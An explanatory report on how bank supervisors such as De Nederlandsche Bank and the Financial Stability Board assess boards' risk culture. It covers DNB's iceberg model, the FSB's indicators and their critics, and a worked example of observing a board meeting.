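# Supervisory Assessment of Bank Risk Culture and Its Use for AI Developers

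## Why bank supervisors began to assess culture

Bank supervisors are public authorities that continuously examine individual banks and can require them to change. Since the 2008 financial crisis, some supervisors have examined a bank's risk culture as well as its capital and controls. Risk culture means the shared norms, attitudes and behaviour that affect how an organisation notices, takes and manages risk. Supervisors examine it through culture assessments, in which outsiders use a structured method to judge how a group, most often a board, decides, leads and communicates, and what risks follow. De Nederlandsche Bank (DNB), the Dutch central bank and bank supervisor, started such a programme around 2010, with psychologists who interview directors and sit in on board meetings. In 2014 the Financial Stability Board (FSB), an international body that issues non-binding guidance to financial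 authorities, published guidance on risk culture with four indicators for supervisors to look at.

DNB designed its method for financial firms. Whether it could also work at frontier AI developers, the companies that build the most capable general-purpose AI models, depends first on what an assessment involves and how well it has worked at banks.

### What a supervisor does

Bank supervisors follow a particular bank from year to year, read its internal reports, question its managers and ask whether it is likely to stay sound. Parliaments and regulators write the rules that hold for all banks, such as how much capital a bank must keep against its loans, though the supervising authority sometimes writes some of these rules too. An auditor, a private accountancy firm hired by the bank, checks once a year whether the accounts give a fair picture.

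Much of bank supervisors' influence is informal. In Starling Insights' *Supervisors on Supervision*, a collection of supervisors' views, DNB's chair of supervision, Steven Maijoor, says that persuasion and well-chosen capital requirements achieve a lot, but that some cases need instructions or fines.

*To catch a frisbee* (Smeehuijzen, Conley and colleagues, 2018) points out that supervisors normally enforce rules, and that it is not obvious what the rules for culture are. The Dutch central bank (DNB) does not prescribe a correct culture or impose formal sanctions for a poor one. Its legal basis is a general duty in the Dutch Financial Supervision Act, which requires banks to organise themselves so that their operations are controlled and sound. DNB reads that duty together with European guidelines under which a bank's non-executives must be able to challenge its executives. DNB argues that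 supervisors must therefore look at behaviour too, because a director can hold the right post and never challenge anyone.

### The lesson DNB drew from 2008

The fullest statement of that case is DNB's *Supervision of Behaviour and Culture*, a book that its specialists wrote for other supervisors in 2015. The book assumes the Dutch company structure, in which a management board of executives runs the firm and a supervisory board of non-executives oversees them. In a British or American company, both groups would normally sit on one board. Firms also have control functions, which are the risk, compliance and internal audit staff who check the units that lend, trade and sell.

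All of this can be in place and still fail. DNB concluded from the crisis that governance structures had been less at fault than the conduct of the directors and managers within them. A risk committee may meet on schedule, with the right members and documents, and still be useless if nobody on it will contradict the chief executive. DNB's *Behaviour and culture in the financial sector*, a plain-language page for the public, gives the example of a board whose members neither ask for criticism nor accept it. Such a board leaves little room for differing opinions and may fail to use expertise it already has.

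The specialists also criticized their own profession. They charted what supervisors had examined before the crisis, with financial and non-financial risks along one axis and backward-looking and forward-looking methods along the other. Most of the work was backward-looking and covered financial reports, controls and compliance. DNB set out to fill the emptier parts of the chart with studies of business models, board effectiveness, and behaviour and culture.

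DNB was not alone in thinking that supervisors needed new tools. In a 2012 speech, Andrew Haldane and Vasileios Madouros of the Bank of England compared regulators relying on outdated tools to a border collie that tries to catch a frisbee by first applying Newton's law of gravity. The frisbee in the title of Smeehuijzen and colleagues' article comes from that speech. Most other authorities raised capital requirements, ran stress tests and demanded plans for winding up failing banks. Their measures aimed at people dealt with individuals. These included rules on bonuses, personal responsibility for senior managers in Britain, and the fit and proper test, under which a supervisor must approve a person before they can take up a board post. DNB uses that test as well, but its culture programme was new in examining the group.

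To show why the group matters, DNB uses the manipulation of Libor, an interest rate that served as a reference for mortgages and many other products. Rabobank paid €774 million in fines, Royal Bank of Scotland €260 million and Deutsche Bank €259 million. Rabobank described the employees concerned as rotten apples and removed them. DNB objects that removing them leaves in place whatever made the misconduct possible, which might include poor leadership, bad strategic choices or the wrong incentives. This is a good reason to examine culture but weak evidence that culture was the cause, and DNB itself says only that such factors could have fostered the manipulation. The scandal also cannot be why the programme exists, since DNB dates it to 2013, three years after the programme began.

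DNB also holds that behaviour has "a certain predictive quality" for later financial performance, so a supervisor who steps in early can prevent trouble. A column on the economics site VoxEU goes further and describes undesirable behaviour today as the root of solvency and liquidity problems tomorrow. In its book, DNB says a large body of research links culture to performance, but the two references it gives there are both DNB publications, one of them a survey of other people's studies. The crisis alone cannot show whether behaviour predicts performance, because finding domineering chief executives at the banks that got into trouble does not reveal how many banks with such chief executives came through unharmed.

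### How the programme began

*The Seven Elements of an Ethical Culture*, a 2009 policy paper, was the starting document. The elements were balanced actions, consistent actions, openness to discussion, leading by example, feasibility, transparency and enforcement. Smeehuijzen and colleagues remark that it is hard to object to any of them, and that they amount to principles of decent management. They also report that the specialists seem to have realised fairly soon that culture itself was too intangible to supervise. Behaviour was easier to supervise because an outsider can observe it and a supervisor can try to influence it directly.

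According to Conley, Williams and colleagues in *Can Soft Regulation Prevent Financial Crises?* (2019), DNB's programme grew out of a unit that dealt with fraud and money laundering, led by a lawyer named Wijnand Nuijts. Before any inspections began, two members of the unit had seven months to review the literature on organisational psychology, leadership, decision-making and corporate culture. From 2010 DNB then recruited four organisational psychologists, two change-management specialists and two lawyers with banking experience for a new expert centre headed by Nuijts.

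From this reading the team took its working model of culture, which follows the management scholar Edgar Schein and pictures culture as an iceberg with three layers. Above the water is behaviour, where the assessors concentrate on how people take decisions, lead and communicate. Just below are group dynamics, the relations and habits that have formed among a group's members. At the bottom is mindset, the beliefs and values that people no longer notice they hold. Mirea Raaijmakers, an organisational psychologist who was instrumental in setting up the programme, treats risk culture in her contribution to Starling Insights' *Supervisors on Supervision* as the part of an organisation's culture that one sees when looking closely at how people manage risk from day to day. She prefers the term "behavioural risk" because she thinks people find "risk culture" confusing, and that talk of culture lets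 them dwell on what they aspire to be and avoid the real issues.

The plan met scepticism both inside and outside DNB. Frank Elderson, the executive director who wrote the foreword to the 2015 book, recalls objections that DNB was exceeding its remit and taking on consultants' work. He answered that DNB's mission is to safeguard financial stability, so anything that may endanger stability concerns it.

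Sources give different dates for when supervisors began to assess culture. Smeehuijzen and colleagues give 2009, DNB's 2015 book gives 2010, and a later DNB review gives 2011. The dates probably mark different steps, since the policy paper appeared in 2009, the specialists arrived from 2010, and the first review of a single theme, decision-making, across several firms took place in 2011.

### How many assessments, and of whom

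Smeehuijzen and colleagues put the team at about ten people and roughly 1.5% of DNB's supervisory capacity. According to the text of DNB's book, the team had conducted 52 assessments by 2015, but the rows of the table beside that text add up to 54. The VoxEU column has slightly lower figures for insurers and pension funds, which bring the total to 52.

| Type of institution | DNB's table | VoxEU |
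|---|---|---|
| Banks | 20 | 20 |
| Insurance companies | 17 | 16 |
| Pension funds | 11 | 10 |
| Trust offices (firms that administer companies for clients) | 6 | 6 |
| Total | 54 | 52 |

The discrepancy is trivial, but how DNB chose the firms matters more. Some assessments followed concerns that ordinary supervision had raised about a particular firm, while others were part of thematic reviews, which examined the same topic at several firms. Most firms in both groups were large, because DNB focuses on institutions whose failure would do the most damage. The assessed firms are therefore not a representative sample of Dutch finance, and the share of boards with serious problems (more than half, by DNB's count) cannot be generalized to the sector. Most assessments covered management boards, and some covered supervisory boards.

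The most recent total is "around 70" assessments, which Nuijts gave in an early 2017 interview cited by Conley and colleagues. That would roughly match the earlier pace of ten a year. DNB's *Moving from reflex to reflection* (2023) looks back on examinations at 19 banks since 2015, nine of them non-Dutch, but gives no running total. DNB returned to some of these banks several times, so there were more assessments than banks. Raaijmakers says that the in-depth reviews were always hard to scale up, and that DNB reached more firms through a yearly risk-profiling exercise.

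### The work in 2026

DNB now supervises culture together with governance, which it defines as how a firm is managed and structured. The method described on its current web page, *Supervision of governance, behaviour and culture*, still resembles the older one. Supervisors look at decision-making, leadership and communication on the board, and then at group dynamics and mindset. The page has no figures on staff or the number of assessments. According to Mondaq's *DNB publishes its vision on supervision 2025-2028*, DNB plans from 2025 to 2028 to look at how governance and behaviour relate to findings in other areas of its supervision.

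The leadership's emphasis may have shifted further than the web page suggests. Maijoor told Starling Insights that he is "reluctant" about assessments of top teams that focus on personal styles and board interactions, because a supervisor must tie its work to its prudential powers and objectives (those that concern a firm's soundness), which is hard to do with such assessments. He would rather look at governance arrangements that shape behaviour, such as a chief executive who is also the dominant shareholder. This is one official's view, not a formal change of policy, but he heads supervision at the authority that pioneered the method, and his doubt is close to the one Elderson had to answer at the start.

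Other authorities have adopted parts of the approach. The euro-area supervisory system, in which the European Central Bank and national authorities examine large banks together, comes closest. DNB writes that examinations of behaviour and culture have also taken place at European level since 2014 and that the European system has adopted its method. *Culture matters*, by the law firm A&O Shearman, confirms that the European Central Bank treats culture as part of its supervision of internal governance and looks for real debate in a bank's management body, but does not confirm that it uses DNB's exact method. Australia's prudential regulator instead required institutions to assess themselves, according to GRIP's *How bank supervisors can better address behavior and culture*. Raaijmakers also counts the Federal Reserve Bank of New York among those that adopted some of the Dutch work, but Conley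 and colleagues describe conferences and a collection of policy resources there, which are very different from observing a board.

### The main sources and their limits

DNB keeps its findings on each firm confidential and anonymised every example in the 2015 book, so outsiders cannot check whether its assessments of particular banks proved right. DNB admits that this prevents it from presenting detailed case studies. The book is also partly promotional, since DNB hoped it would inspire other supervisors to start similar work. In its support, DNB cites an evaluation it commissioned from a consultancy that it calls independent. The consultancy heard from board members of nine institutions, experts and other stakeholders, and found reactions positive overall. However, Smeehuijzen and colleagues, writing in 2018, say that there had been no research by independent third parties before theirs.

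The 2023 review takes a longer view and is more self-critical. In it, DNB concedes that a supervisor's detailed questions and demands may strengthen habits it wants banks to lose, such as rushing to quick fixes. But two DNB researchers wrote the review, it covers only banks, and a concern about behaviour or culture had prompted most of the examinations. DNB adds that it tailors each examination to the firm, so firms can be compared only to a certain extent.

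The main outside account is therefore the interview study by John Conley, Cynthia Williams, Lodewijk Smeehuijzen and Deborah Rupp, academics in law and organisational psychology. Its 2018 Dutch article and 2019 English article rest on the same 25 interviews, so they count as one piece of evidence. Nine interviewees worked or had worked on the programme at DNB. Ten came from supervised firms, including the chief executives of two of the three largest Dutch banks, and six were lawyers, advisers and others who know the sector. The interviews were held in English in 2016 and lasted about an hour on average. The researchers asked about each person's experience of the supervision, its effectiveness and possible improvements, and let interviewees discuss these topics freely.

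The researchers used an opportunity sample, inviting widely and interviewing everyone who accepted. They believe they reached all the DNB staff involved, but they cannot tell whether the bankers who agreed to talk differ from those who declined, and they make no claim about how common any opinion is. DNB's management refused to let them quote its staff, so the study quotes the bankers, who are sometimes very blunt, but paraphrases the supervisors or draws on what DNB had already published. Conley and colleagues found the reception generally positive and the tangible effect unproven, and they suspect that Dutch business culture partly explains the welcome.

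## The criteria a supervisor judges risk culture against

An assessor has to choose a standard before the first interview, because a note that nobody contradicted the chief executive counts as a finding only if the assessor has grounds to treat silence as a problem. Bank supervisors have two main sources for such a standard. The FSB lists signs of a sound risk culture that a supervisor can look for at any bank. DNB uses a model of how groups behave to ask what risks follow from a particular board's conduct. Both say they have no ideal culture in mind, but critics have doubted both claims.

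### The FSB's foundations and indicators

The Financial Stability Board (FSB) published its *Guidance on Supervisory Interaction with Financial Institutions on Risk Culture* in April 2014, after consulting on a 2013 draft of the same title. The FSB calls a risk culture sound if it consistently supports awareness of risk and good judgement in taking it, so that people notice new risks and activities that exceed the bank's risk appetite, report them upwards and deal with them in time. A bank's risk appetite is the kinds and amounts of risk that its board has decided to accept.

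The guidance starts from three foundational elements, which the FSB had already covered in other papers. The first is risk governance, which includes the duties of the board, the standing of the chief risk officer (the executive in charge of measuring and limiting risk) and the independence of internal audit. The second is a risk appetite framework, through which the board sets its limits and the business units learn what they are. The third is compensation, which should reflect the risks an employee takes on the bank's behalf as well as the revenue the employee brings in. The FSB wrote in the draft that these elements contribute to a sound culture but do not determine it.

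The FSB uses four indicators to judge the culture itself. The draft broke them down into 33 concrete signs, 13 of them under tone from the top. The table paraphrases some of the draft's signs. The FSB later reworded parts of the list.

| Indicator | Some of the signs |
|---|---|
| Tone from the top | Leaders compare the risk culture they have with the one they want. They make sure that somebody credible challenges unusually profitable business lines. They track how quickly managers deal with problems that auditors and supervisors raise. |
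| Accountability | Units warn each other about unexpected risks. Excessive risk-taking has consequences even when it made money. Employees can voice discomfort about a product without alleging wrongdoing. |
| Effective communication and challenge | People express alternative views in practice, and managers respect them. The chief risk officer has the same standing as the heads of the business lines and uses direct access to the board. |
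| Incentives | Annual reviews take in audit results and supervisors' findings. Bonuses depend partly on respect for risk limits. Succession plans treat the chief risk officer as a possible chief executive. |

The FSB wants supervisors to consider the indicators together, since each gives only a partial picture. It also wants them to draw on all their ordinary work instead of holding a separate culture inspection. If three inspections in a row find that breached limits were reported late, for example, the supervisor should ask which habits or attitudes cause the delays and raise that cause with the board before it does more damage. The supervisor also examines how the bank studies its own culture, such as through staff surveys or independent reviews.

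Julie Dickson, the Canadian bank superintendent who chaired the Financial Stability Board group responsible for the guidance, said in the board's press release that risk culture had long been an informal part of supervision. She expected the guidance to help supervisors form and express a view of it.

### What respondents objected to

The Financial Stability Board published 28 responses to the draft. Many came from banks, insurers and their trade associations, which had an interest in light supervision, but several of the objections are still valid.

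The most common fear was box-ticking. Andrés Portilla of the Institute of International Finance and David Strongin of the Global Financial Markets Association, two bodies that represent large financial firms, supported the FSB's aim. But they warned that a mechanical review could overwhelm boards and take up time directors might otherwise spend thinking about new risks (Portilla and Strongin, 2014). They also wanted more attention to middle managers, who pass on the leadership's values in daily work.

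In *To boldly supervise* (2014), the risk and behaviour consultancy Paradigm Risk Consulting objected to the word "indicator" because it implies that a sign directly drives the culture, so that a bank could improve its culture by improving the sign. It preferred plainer words such as "behaviours" and "signs". It also argued that even a well-meant list gives supervisors the impression that nothing outside it matters.

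Paradigm opened its response with a passage from the philosopher Karl Popper, who wrote that uncritical people look for confirmations of their pet theories, find them, and overlook whatever might refute them. A supervisor who already believes that bad culture causes bank failures could do the same, recording conflict if a board argues and conformity if it agrees. Paradigm added that supervisors would lack the training and neutrality to observe a culture objectively, and that what they chose to look at would shape what they concluded. The draft lists 33 signs, but none involves seeking evidence against a first impression. Paradigm had something to gain from telling the FSB to consult experts, since it sells advice on organisational culture and used its response to publicise its own research project, but that does not weaken Popper's point.

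The best evidence came from Simon Ashby, Michael Power and Tommaso Palermo, three academics who had spent 18 months studying how British banks and insurers tried to manage risk culture, and had held more than 60 interviews, focus groups and workshops. Their *Feedback on the FSB's Consultative Document* reported that one firm was satisfied with its culture but struggled to demonstrate it to supervisors, especially in parts of the business where people act more than they write. Some firms complained that an organisation could look worse than another merely because the other kept better records. These accounts come from firms that were annoyed with their supervisors, and the academics could not check independently whose culture was better. But any supervisor who gives credit for documents would favour firms that keep better records.

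As a remedy, the three academics also proposed asking questions that a bank cannot answer with a statement of good intentions. The draft's first sign was that leaders are committed to an effective risk appetite statement, but any board can declare that commitment and produce a document to match. One of the academics' questions was whether risk staff lead or follow when the bank changes its risk limits, which is much harder to bluff about. Another was whether the firm ever pushes back against its regulator and, if not, whether it knows why.

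Two further objections concerned the FSB's idea of a good bank. Ashby and colleagues saw a bias towards caution in the debate and asked the FSB to describe a bank that takes a lot of risk and still has a sound culture. They argued that if the FSB's real worry was that society did not want such a bank to exist, it should say so instead of calling the culture bad. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2014), a business federation, feared that one set of expectations would push large institutions towards the same style of risk management, concentrating risk across the system instead of reducing it.

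### What the FSB changed

The Financial Stability Board made several changes in the final text that match these complaints. It said it had revised the guidance after the comments, but that statement does not show which comment led to which change. The Board told supervisors to avoid treating the indicators as a checklist, reworded the instruction that they should "constantly assess" culture, and widened the indicator that the draft had called "effective challenge" to include communication. Ashby and colleagues had made the related observation that risk staff in some firms had more influence as partners of the business than as its critics.

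The definition of risk culture also changed. The draft cited one from the Institute of International Finance, which Paradigm attacked as poorly researched, while the final version refers to an institution's norms, attitudes and behaviours related to risk. The draft said it would not define a "good" or "bad" culture, and the final guidance says instead that it does not define a "target" culture. The final guidance also refers to the soundness of a culture rather than its strength. Paradigm had objected both to a target that managers could aim for and to treating strength as a virtue in itself.

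The Global Federation of Insurance Associations (GFIA) asked the FSB to give more prominence to the statement that supervisors must take a more active approach without unduly influencing the strategic decisions of a bank's management. The FSB moved the statement to the start of its general guidance. The FSB also adopted Paradigm's phrase about systems that price the cost of risk within a firm. A trading desk that pays internally for the risk it creates will look less profitable, so its traders should take that risk into account.

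The FSB still wants supervisors to count a bank's willingness to document its risk culture in their overall assessment, which is the part that troubled Ashby and colleagues most. An assessor who uses the FSB's signs should therefore treat documents as a starting point for questions and expect some well-run firms to have few of them.

### DNB's iceberg

DNB's iceberg differs from a list of signs because each of its lower layers, group dynamics and then mindset, offers an explanation of the one above. At the level of behaviour, an assessor might see that a board approves large loans after a few minutes' discussion. The reason may lie in the group's dynamics, if members have learned to settle disagreements in private with the chief executive. That habit may in turn rest on a belief, perhaps that open argument shows disloyalty. If DNB only demanded longer discussions, the board could meet for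 longer without disagreeing any more openly.

According to its 2015 book, DNB looks for such patterns on a management board, judges what risk each one poses to the firm's soundness and stability, and tries to reduce that risk. The standard is therefore the likely harm to the firm, so DNB can say that it does not prescribe a good culture. Two boards can run their meetings very differently and both meet this standard. DNB's examples of typical risks are herd behaviour that leads to losses, informal decision-making that makes the formal organisation pointless, and a lack of self-reflection that stops a firm from learning.

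Edgar Schein's work, on which DNB based the model, supports its caution about ideals. Paradigm quotes him as saying that a strong culture, meaning one held by a stable and similar group with long and intense shared experience, may or may not go with effectiveness. It matters more whether the culture's content fits the problems the organisation faces. Directors who have worked together for fifteen years may trust each other enough to argue freely, or they may have stopped noticing what they agree on.

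The method is also most exposed to Popper's problem in the lower layers. An outsider can see who speaks at a meeting and check the minutes, but has to rely on interviews and inference to identify a belief about loyalty, and a clever assessor can infer a belief to fit almost any behaviour. The consultancy Paradigm made a similar distinction in its response to the FSB. It thought supervisors were safer assessing specific behaviours, which people can often verify, than culture as such. It also thought observation was usually more reliable than staff surveys, because individual opinions do not show how a group interacts. Both views were close to DNB's existing practice, although Paradigm still regarded intervention in a firm's culture as a last resort.

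### Mirror or unwritten rule

Some bankers and lawyers complain that DNB has unwritten views, not stated in any law, about how a bank should be run, for instance that a chief executive should not be dominant. DNB answers that it only shows the board its own behaviour.

DNB's own book makes it hard to accept that DNB only holds up a mirror to banks. To count the boards with serious problems, DNB needed a view of what a problem is. The book lists a dominant chief executive combined with docile board members among the risks found, and most of its practical chapters contain a part on what DNB expects. DNB also wrote that the lesson of the crisis was to be a "prescriptive and authoritative supervisor, in dialogue with the financial sector", and that its culture work had in some cases led to the dismissal of board members. Directors who know this, and who know that DNB also decides who passes the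 fit and proper test, are likely to take its observations as instructions.

Still, the supervisor's view is less arbitrary than its critics suggest, because it rests partly on European guidelines that DNB already uses. A finding that the non-executives cannot challenge the chief executive, for example, applies those guidelines. But the guidelines leave some questions open, such as how much disagreement is enough, or whether a forceful manner is a fault when colleagues still speak up. DNB's specialists answer these questions using psychology and experience, and the bank learns the answers only when it receives its confidential report.

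The U.S. Chamber of Commerce made the same complaint about the FSB's draft, saying that a bank could comply with every law and regulation and still fail its supervisor's subjective tests. For a supervisor who remembers 2008, this is partly the purpose, since formal compliance did not keep banks safe. But the Chamber is right that a bank needs some way to know in advance what its supervisor will hold against it.

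Conley and colleagues call this kind of supervision "soft" because it relies on education and persuasion, with sanctions in the background. They contrast it with American practice, in which prosecutors and other authorities have considered a company's culture when settling cases against it. There, culture affects how severely the authorities treat a company already suspected of an offence. DNB judges culture before anyone has broken a rule, so it has a better chance of preventing harm but cannot point to an offence to justify the intrusion.

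Some supervisors are themselves uneasy about judging culture. One participant in the Starling Insights collection imagined how a firm feels when the supervisor singles it out for behaviour its competitors share. Another warned that discussions of culture can, at worst, become disputes in which supervisors offer opinions that managers do not understand or accept. Charles Randell, a former chair of Britain's Financial Conduct Authority, told Starling Insights that culture was a "woolly mammoth" compared with more tangible rules. The collection also records a worry that supervisors who confuse culture with values may end up making moral judgements.

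Supervisors can publish their criteria, as the Prudential Regulation Authority, which supervises British banks, did in June 2014. Its *Identifying serious failings in the culture of firms* (2014) lists evidence such as weak risk, compliance and audit staff with too little say at board level. The last item is any other evidence of failings in culture that its supervisors identify. The European Central Bank published a draft guide on governance and risk culture for consultation in July 2024. Published criteria let a bank prepare and give it something to dispute. They cannot settle in advance whether a particular silence in a boardroom means agreement or fear, and the catch-all item in the British list reflects this limit.

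### One bank, judged twice

Suppose a bank has had the same chief executive for eleven years and has made more money than its rivals in most of them. He chose most of his colleagues on the management board. The bank has a clear risk appetite statement, a risk committee, a whistleblowing line and bonus rules that penalise breaches of limits. Its fastest-growing business is lending to property developers, which was his idea. The board has approved every proposal he has made in the past two years.

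A supervisor using the FSB's signs would approve of much at the bank. The chief executive talks about risk and follows the procedures himself, which counts towards tone from the top. The bank can show that it punished breaches even when they were profitable, and the chief risk officer attends the right committees and has access to the non-executives. The supervisor would also find two gaps. Nobody is ready to succeed the chief executive, and the bank cannot easily show who has challenged the property business, although the draft asks for such evidence when a business line is unusually profitable. A supervisor who followed the FSB's instruction to look for root causes would ask why nobody had challenged the bank's most profitable idea, and would then need a way to find out. A hurried one would record a good culture with two points to fix.

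DNB's model starts from that question. Its assessors might learn that the chief executive gives his opinion first and that the others then ask only about details. They might also learn that the chief risk officer had doubts about the property loans but raised them with him beforehand, and the board never discussed them. In interviews, several directors might explain that he has been right before. His past success would then help explain their silence, and it should not reassure the supervisor. The risk is that the board can no longer correct him, and the accounts will not reveal this until he makes a large mistake. The board would have to change how it prepares and discusses decisions, because another policy document would not change the habit.

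Suppose the chief executive is just as forceful, but he asks each colleague for objections before he speaks, and last year he dropped an acquisition after the chief risk officer opposed it. Under DNB's approach the main concern largely disappears, because the harm came from the combination of a dominant leader and a docile board. A supervisor who applied the FSB's 2013 draft literally might still mark the bank down, because the draft asked for mechanisms, such as succession planning, to lessen the influence of "dominant personalities", whatever their effect on decisions. The FSB reworded this indicator in the final guidance. Portilla and Strongin had replied to the draft that a bank should already have checks and balances in its decision-making, which are better to test than a leader's personality.

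Neither standard protects the bank from an assessor who already believes that successful, forceful chief executives are dangerous. Such an assessor could read the private conversation about property loans as suppression and the abandoned acquisition as staged, while a colleague who admired the bank could read the same events as efficient preparation and proof of openness. Whoever commissions an assessment can reduce this risk by having the assessors write down, before the first interview, what they would accept as evidence that colleagues really challenge the chief executive.

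## Watching a board meeting

Bankers argue more about board observation than about most other parts of a Dutch inspection. Assessors sit in on a board meeting and record how the members conduct it, without judging whether their decisions are good business. They can see for themselves some of what directors claim to do in interviews and documents, although the directors know they are being watched.

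### What the observers look for

DNB sends two people to watch a board meeting, often late in the inspection. They note how members speak to each other, how often and how long each one talks, and whose remarks affect the outcome. They also watch faces, posture and whether people listen. They want to know how much room the board leaves for differing views, whom the chair invites to speak, and who leads informally, meaning who has the most influence on the discussion regardless of position.

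To judge the room for dissent, the observers watch whether members who take a minority view keep to it once the majority disagrees. They also watch whether the board can argue hard and stay on the subject, or turns to personal attacks or goes quiet. A chair who pushes a preferred solution can shorten a debate without forbidding anyone to speak.

Speaking time is easy to count but can be misleading. DNB points out that a director who holds several portfolios will naturally do much of the talking when those subjects come up. It has also seen meetings in which one side of the table took part and the rest sat in silence. In one form of silence, which DNB calls "courteous compliance", some members make proposals, others support them, and the group seems to agree when it may not. In "covert opposition", members go along in public and keep their doubts to themselves. In interviews, some executives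 have criticised a colleague's plans and said they could not tell him because he never listens.

Small exchanges can matter as much as long speeches. At one meeting, a member asked a question to clarify the minutes, and a colleague told him to read more carefully. DNB took this as a personal reply to a question about content. On other boards, members of the finance and risk committee answered non-experts irritably, and the non-experts became reluctant to ask simple but fundamental questions. An observer who followed only the technical argument might think the experts were just saving time.

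DNB accepts that one meeting is not enough for major conclusions, and describes its inspection results as a snapshot. In its experience, observation strengthens a picture that has already emerged from other evidence, such as board papers and interviews with directors. This is also a weakness, because observers arrive with a theory about the board. DNB's own list of group biases includes confirmation bias. Observers who have heard in six interviews that the chief executive dominates will probably notice each of his interruptions and may miss the times he gives way. An easy precaution would be to pick a second observer who has not read the interview notes.

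### Two hours in numbers

Suppose the chief executive chairs a two-hour meeting of a six-member management board. Most of the meeting is about a proposal from the head of retail banking to buy a small online lender. The observers count the minutes each director speaks and the objections each one raises. They count an objection as answered if a colleague responds to its substance with an argument, a figure or a change to the proposal. The board approves the purchase without changes.

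| Director | Minutes speaking | Objections raised | Objections answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chief executive (chair) | 46 | 0 | 0 |
| Head of retail banking | 31 | 0 | 0 |
| Chief financial officer | 16 | 2 | 2 |
| Chief risk officer | 8 | 3 | 1 |
| Chief operating officer | 7 | 1 | 1 |
| Head of corporate lending | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 111 | 6 | 4 |

Pauses and a short break took up the other nine minutes.

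An assessor who suspects that the chief executive dominates the board will find support here. The chief executive and the head of retail banking spoke for 77 of the 111 minutes of talk, or 69%. The chief risk officer, who is supposed to find the weak points in such a purchase, spoke for eight minutes and got no reply to two of his three objections. The head of corporate lending hardly spoke, and the proposal did not change during the meeting.

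Another assessor could see a well-prepared board doing its work. The head of retail banking had to explain his own proposal, and a chair has to introduce items and sum up, so both would talk a lot on a healthy board too. Speaking briefly need not mean offering little challenge. *Why the simple act of asking is every director's responsibility*, an article in The Conversation that draws on its authors' studies of boards, reports that questions took up around 5% of meeting time but made up 15% of the interactions, because answers tend to be much longer. The chief risk officer could have made three serious objections in eight minutes. The two that nobody answered may have repeated points that the board had settled a week before.

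The table does not show the order in which people spoke, but the observers should have it in their notes. If the chief executive praised the purchase in his opening remarks, the others were objecting to something he had already endorsed in front of them. Earlier drafts of the proposal would help more. If the price fell or a new condition appeared after a memo from the chief risk officer, that would show that the board had listened to him before the meeting. Identical drafts and minutes that leave out his two unanswered objections would point towards domination.

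The assessors can also ask the chief risk officer what happened to his objections, and the head of corporate lending what he thought of the purchase. The head of corporate lending may say that he had read the papers and agreed, or that there was no point in speaking. Finally, the assessors can attend a meeting where another director's business is the main item. If the chief executive's share of the talk falls well below the 41% he had here, the agenda probably explains much of the table. If his share stays about the same and objections to the plans he favours still go unanswered, his conduct is the better explanation.

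### How typical is one meeting?

Even a board that does challenge its chief executive will not do so every time, so one meeting without a challenge can easily mislead an observer. In a study by the finance researchers Schwartz-Ziv and Weisbach, boards took some kind of initiative or did not vote with the chief executive in 63% of meetings. An observer would have seen neither sign in the other 37%. If a board had that average rate at every meeting, independently of the last, an observer would see two meetings in a row with neither sign about 14% of the time, and three about 5% of the time. This is only a rough guide, because real boards differ from the average and their agendas carry over from one month to the next.

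Academic researchers have studied boards more systematically, though the most detailed studies cover very few boards. *Inside the boardroom* (Bezemer, Nicholson and Pugliese, 2014) analysed videotaped meetings at two Australian companies and checked them against interviews, short surveys and documents. Nicholson, Pugliese and Bezemer (2017) compared two matched boards over three videotaped meetings. They coded individual and group behaviour and analysed its sequence to find the routines boards use to hold managers to account. This goes further than counting objections, because the researchers can follow what happens after someone raises one. Pugliese, Nicholson and Bezemer (2014) argue that studies of directors' backgrounds are unlikely to detect group problems such as polarisation, in which discussion pushes members towards more extreme views.

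*Effective boards of directors* drew on broader evidence, with direct observation of 21 boards or committee meetings and interviews with 194 people. It suggested that a board's process may matter at least as much as its structure, and it sorted directors partly by whether they dissented and whether they persuaded others. A supervisor could also separate dissent from persuasion. The chief risk officer in the example dissents, but nothing in the table shows that he persuades anyone.

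Unlike notes, video lets a second person code the same meeting without knowing what the first one concluded. But being watched on camera still influences directors. Directors who let academics film them also risk less than directors observed by a supervisor, because a supervisor has a say in who keeps their post.

### What boards keep out of the room

Bankers disagree about how much the observers change a meeting. One told Conley and colleagues that the board had resolved to behave well, but that "after five minutes" nobody noticed the observers any more. Alex Wynaendts, then chief executive of the insurer Aegon, told the magazine *Vrij Nederland* in 2013 that he had wondered whether an observation would work, but that the meeting became completely normal within minutes. Another banker said he told the supervisors after a three-hour meeting that he could have been acting. They replied that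 a real macho chief executive could keep that up for only half an hour.

A bank chief executive told Conley and colleagues that he had asked the others at an observed meeting why they were acting weird. He said his board worked through its disagreements beforehand because the supervisors might completely misinterpret them. A consultant reported that clients postponed sensitive topics until the observers had gone. These are single accounts, and the consultant's is second-hand, so they don't show how common such behavior is.

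The two groups of bankers may both be right. Directors can forget the observers after five minutes even if someone removed the difficult items from the agenda the week before. The supervisors' point about the macho chief executive concerns manners, which are hard to fake for three hours, but a board can postpone an item without any acting.

A board may have reasons to hide its disagreements from supervisors, though Conley and colleagues found this odd because supervisors had repeatedly told them that robust debate is a sign of health. DNB values disagreement about the task but regards personal conflict as harmful, and warns that the first can turn into the second. A director cannot know beforehand how an observer will classify a raised voice, and may believe that the answer will affect his career. One interviewee regarded every meeting with DNB as part of his fit and proper test, although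 DNB's staff say there is no direct connection. Some items are also sensitive for ordinary reasons. Even a board with an open culture may want to know the size of newly discovered losses in its loan book before it discusses them in front of its supervisor.

The resulting bias towards calm can mislead observers in two ways. They may mistake a board with bitter conflicts for a harmonious one, or a board that argued fiercely the day before for a docile one. The chief executive who hid his board's arguments to avoid looking dysfunctional therefore risked looking dominant instead. Supervisors can learn little from calm but more from bad behaviour, because a chief executive who humiliates a colleague in front of two supervisors is unlikely to be gentler without them. Lively debate falls somewhere in between. Directors know that supervisors like it and could arrange an objection or two, but it is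 harder to stage a colleague changing his mind on a proposal that matters to him.

### Remedies and their costs

The most direct remedy, which Conley and colleagues recommend, is to observe more meetings. This takes fairly little staff time. If two observers each need a day per meeting to read the papers, attend and write up notes, two extra meetings add four working days per inspection. At about ten inspections a year, that is forty days for a team of about ten people. But if the board meets monthly, the inspection takes two months longer, and the directors have to put up with the supervisor throughout. A board will find it harder to postpone a sensitive item for a whole quarter than for one meeting, though it can still settle its arguments before each meeting.

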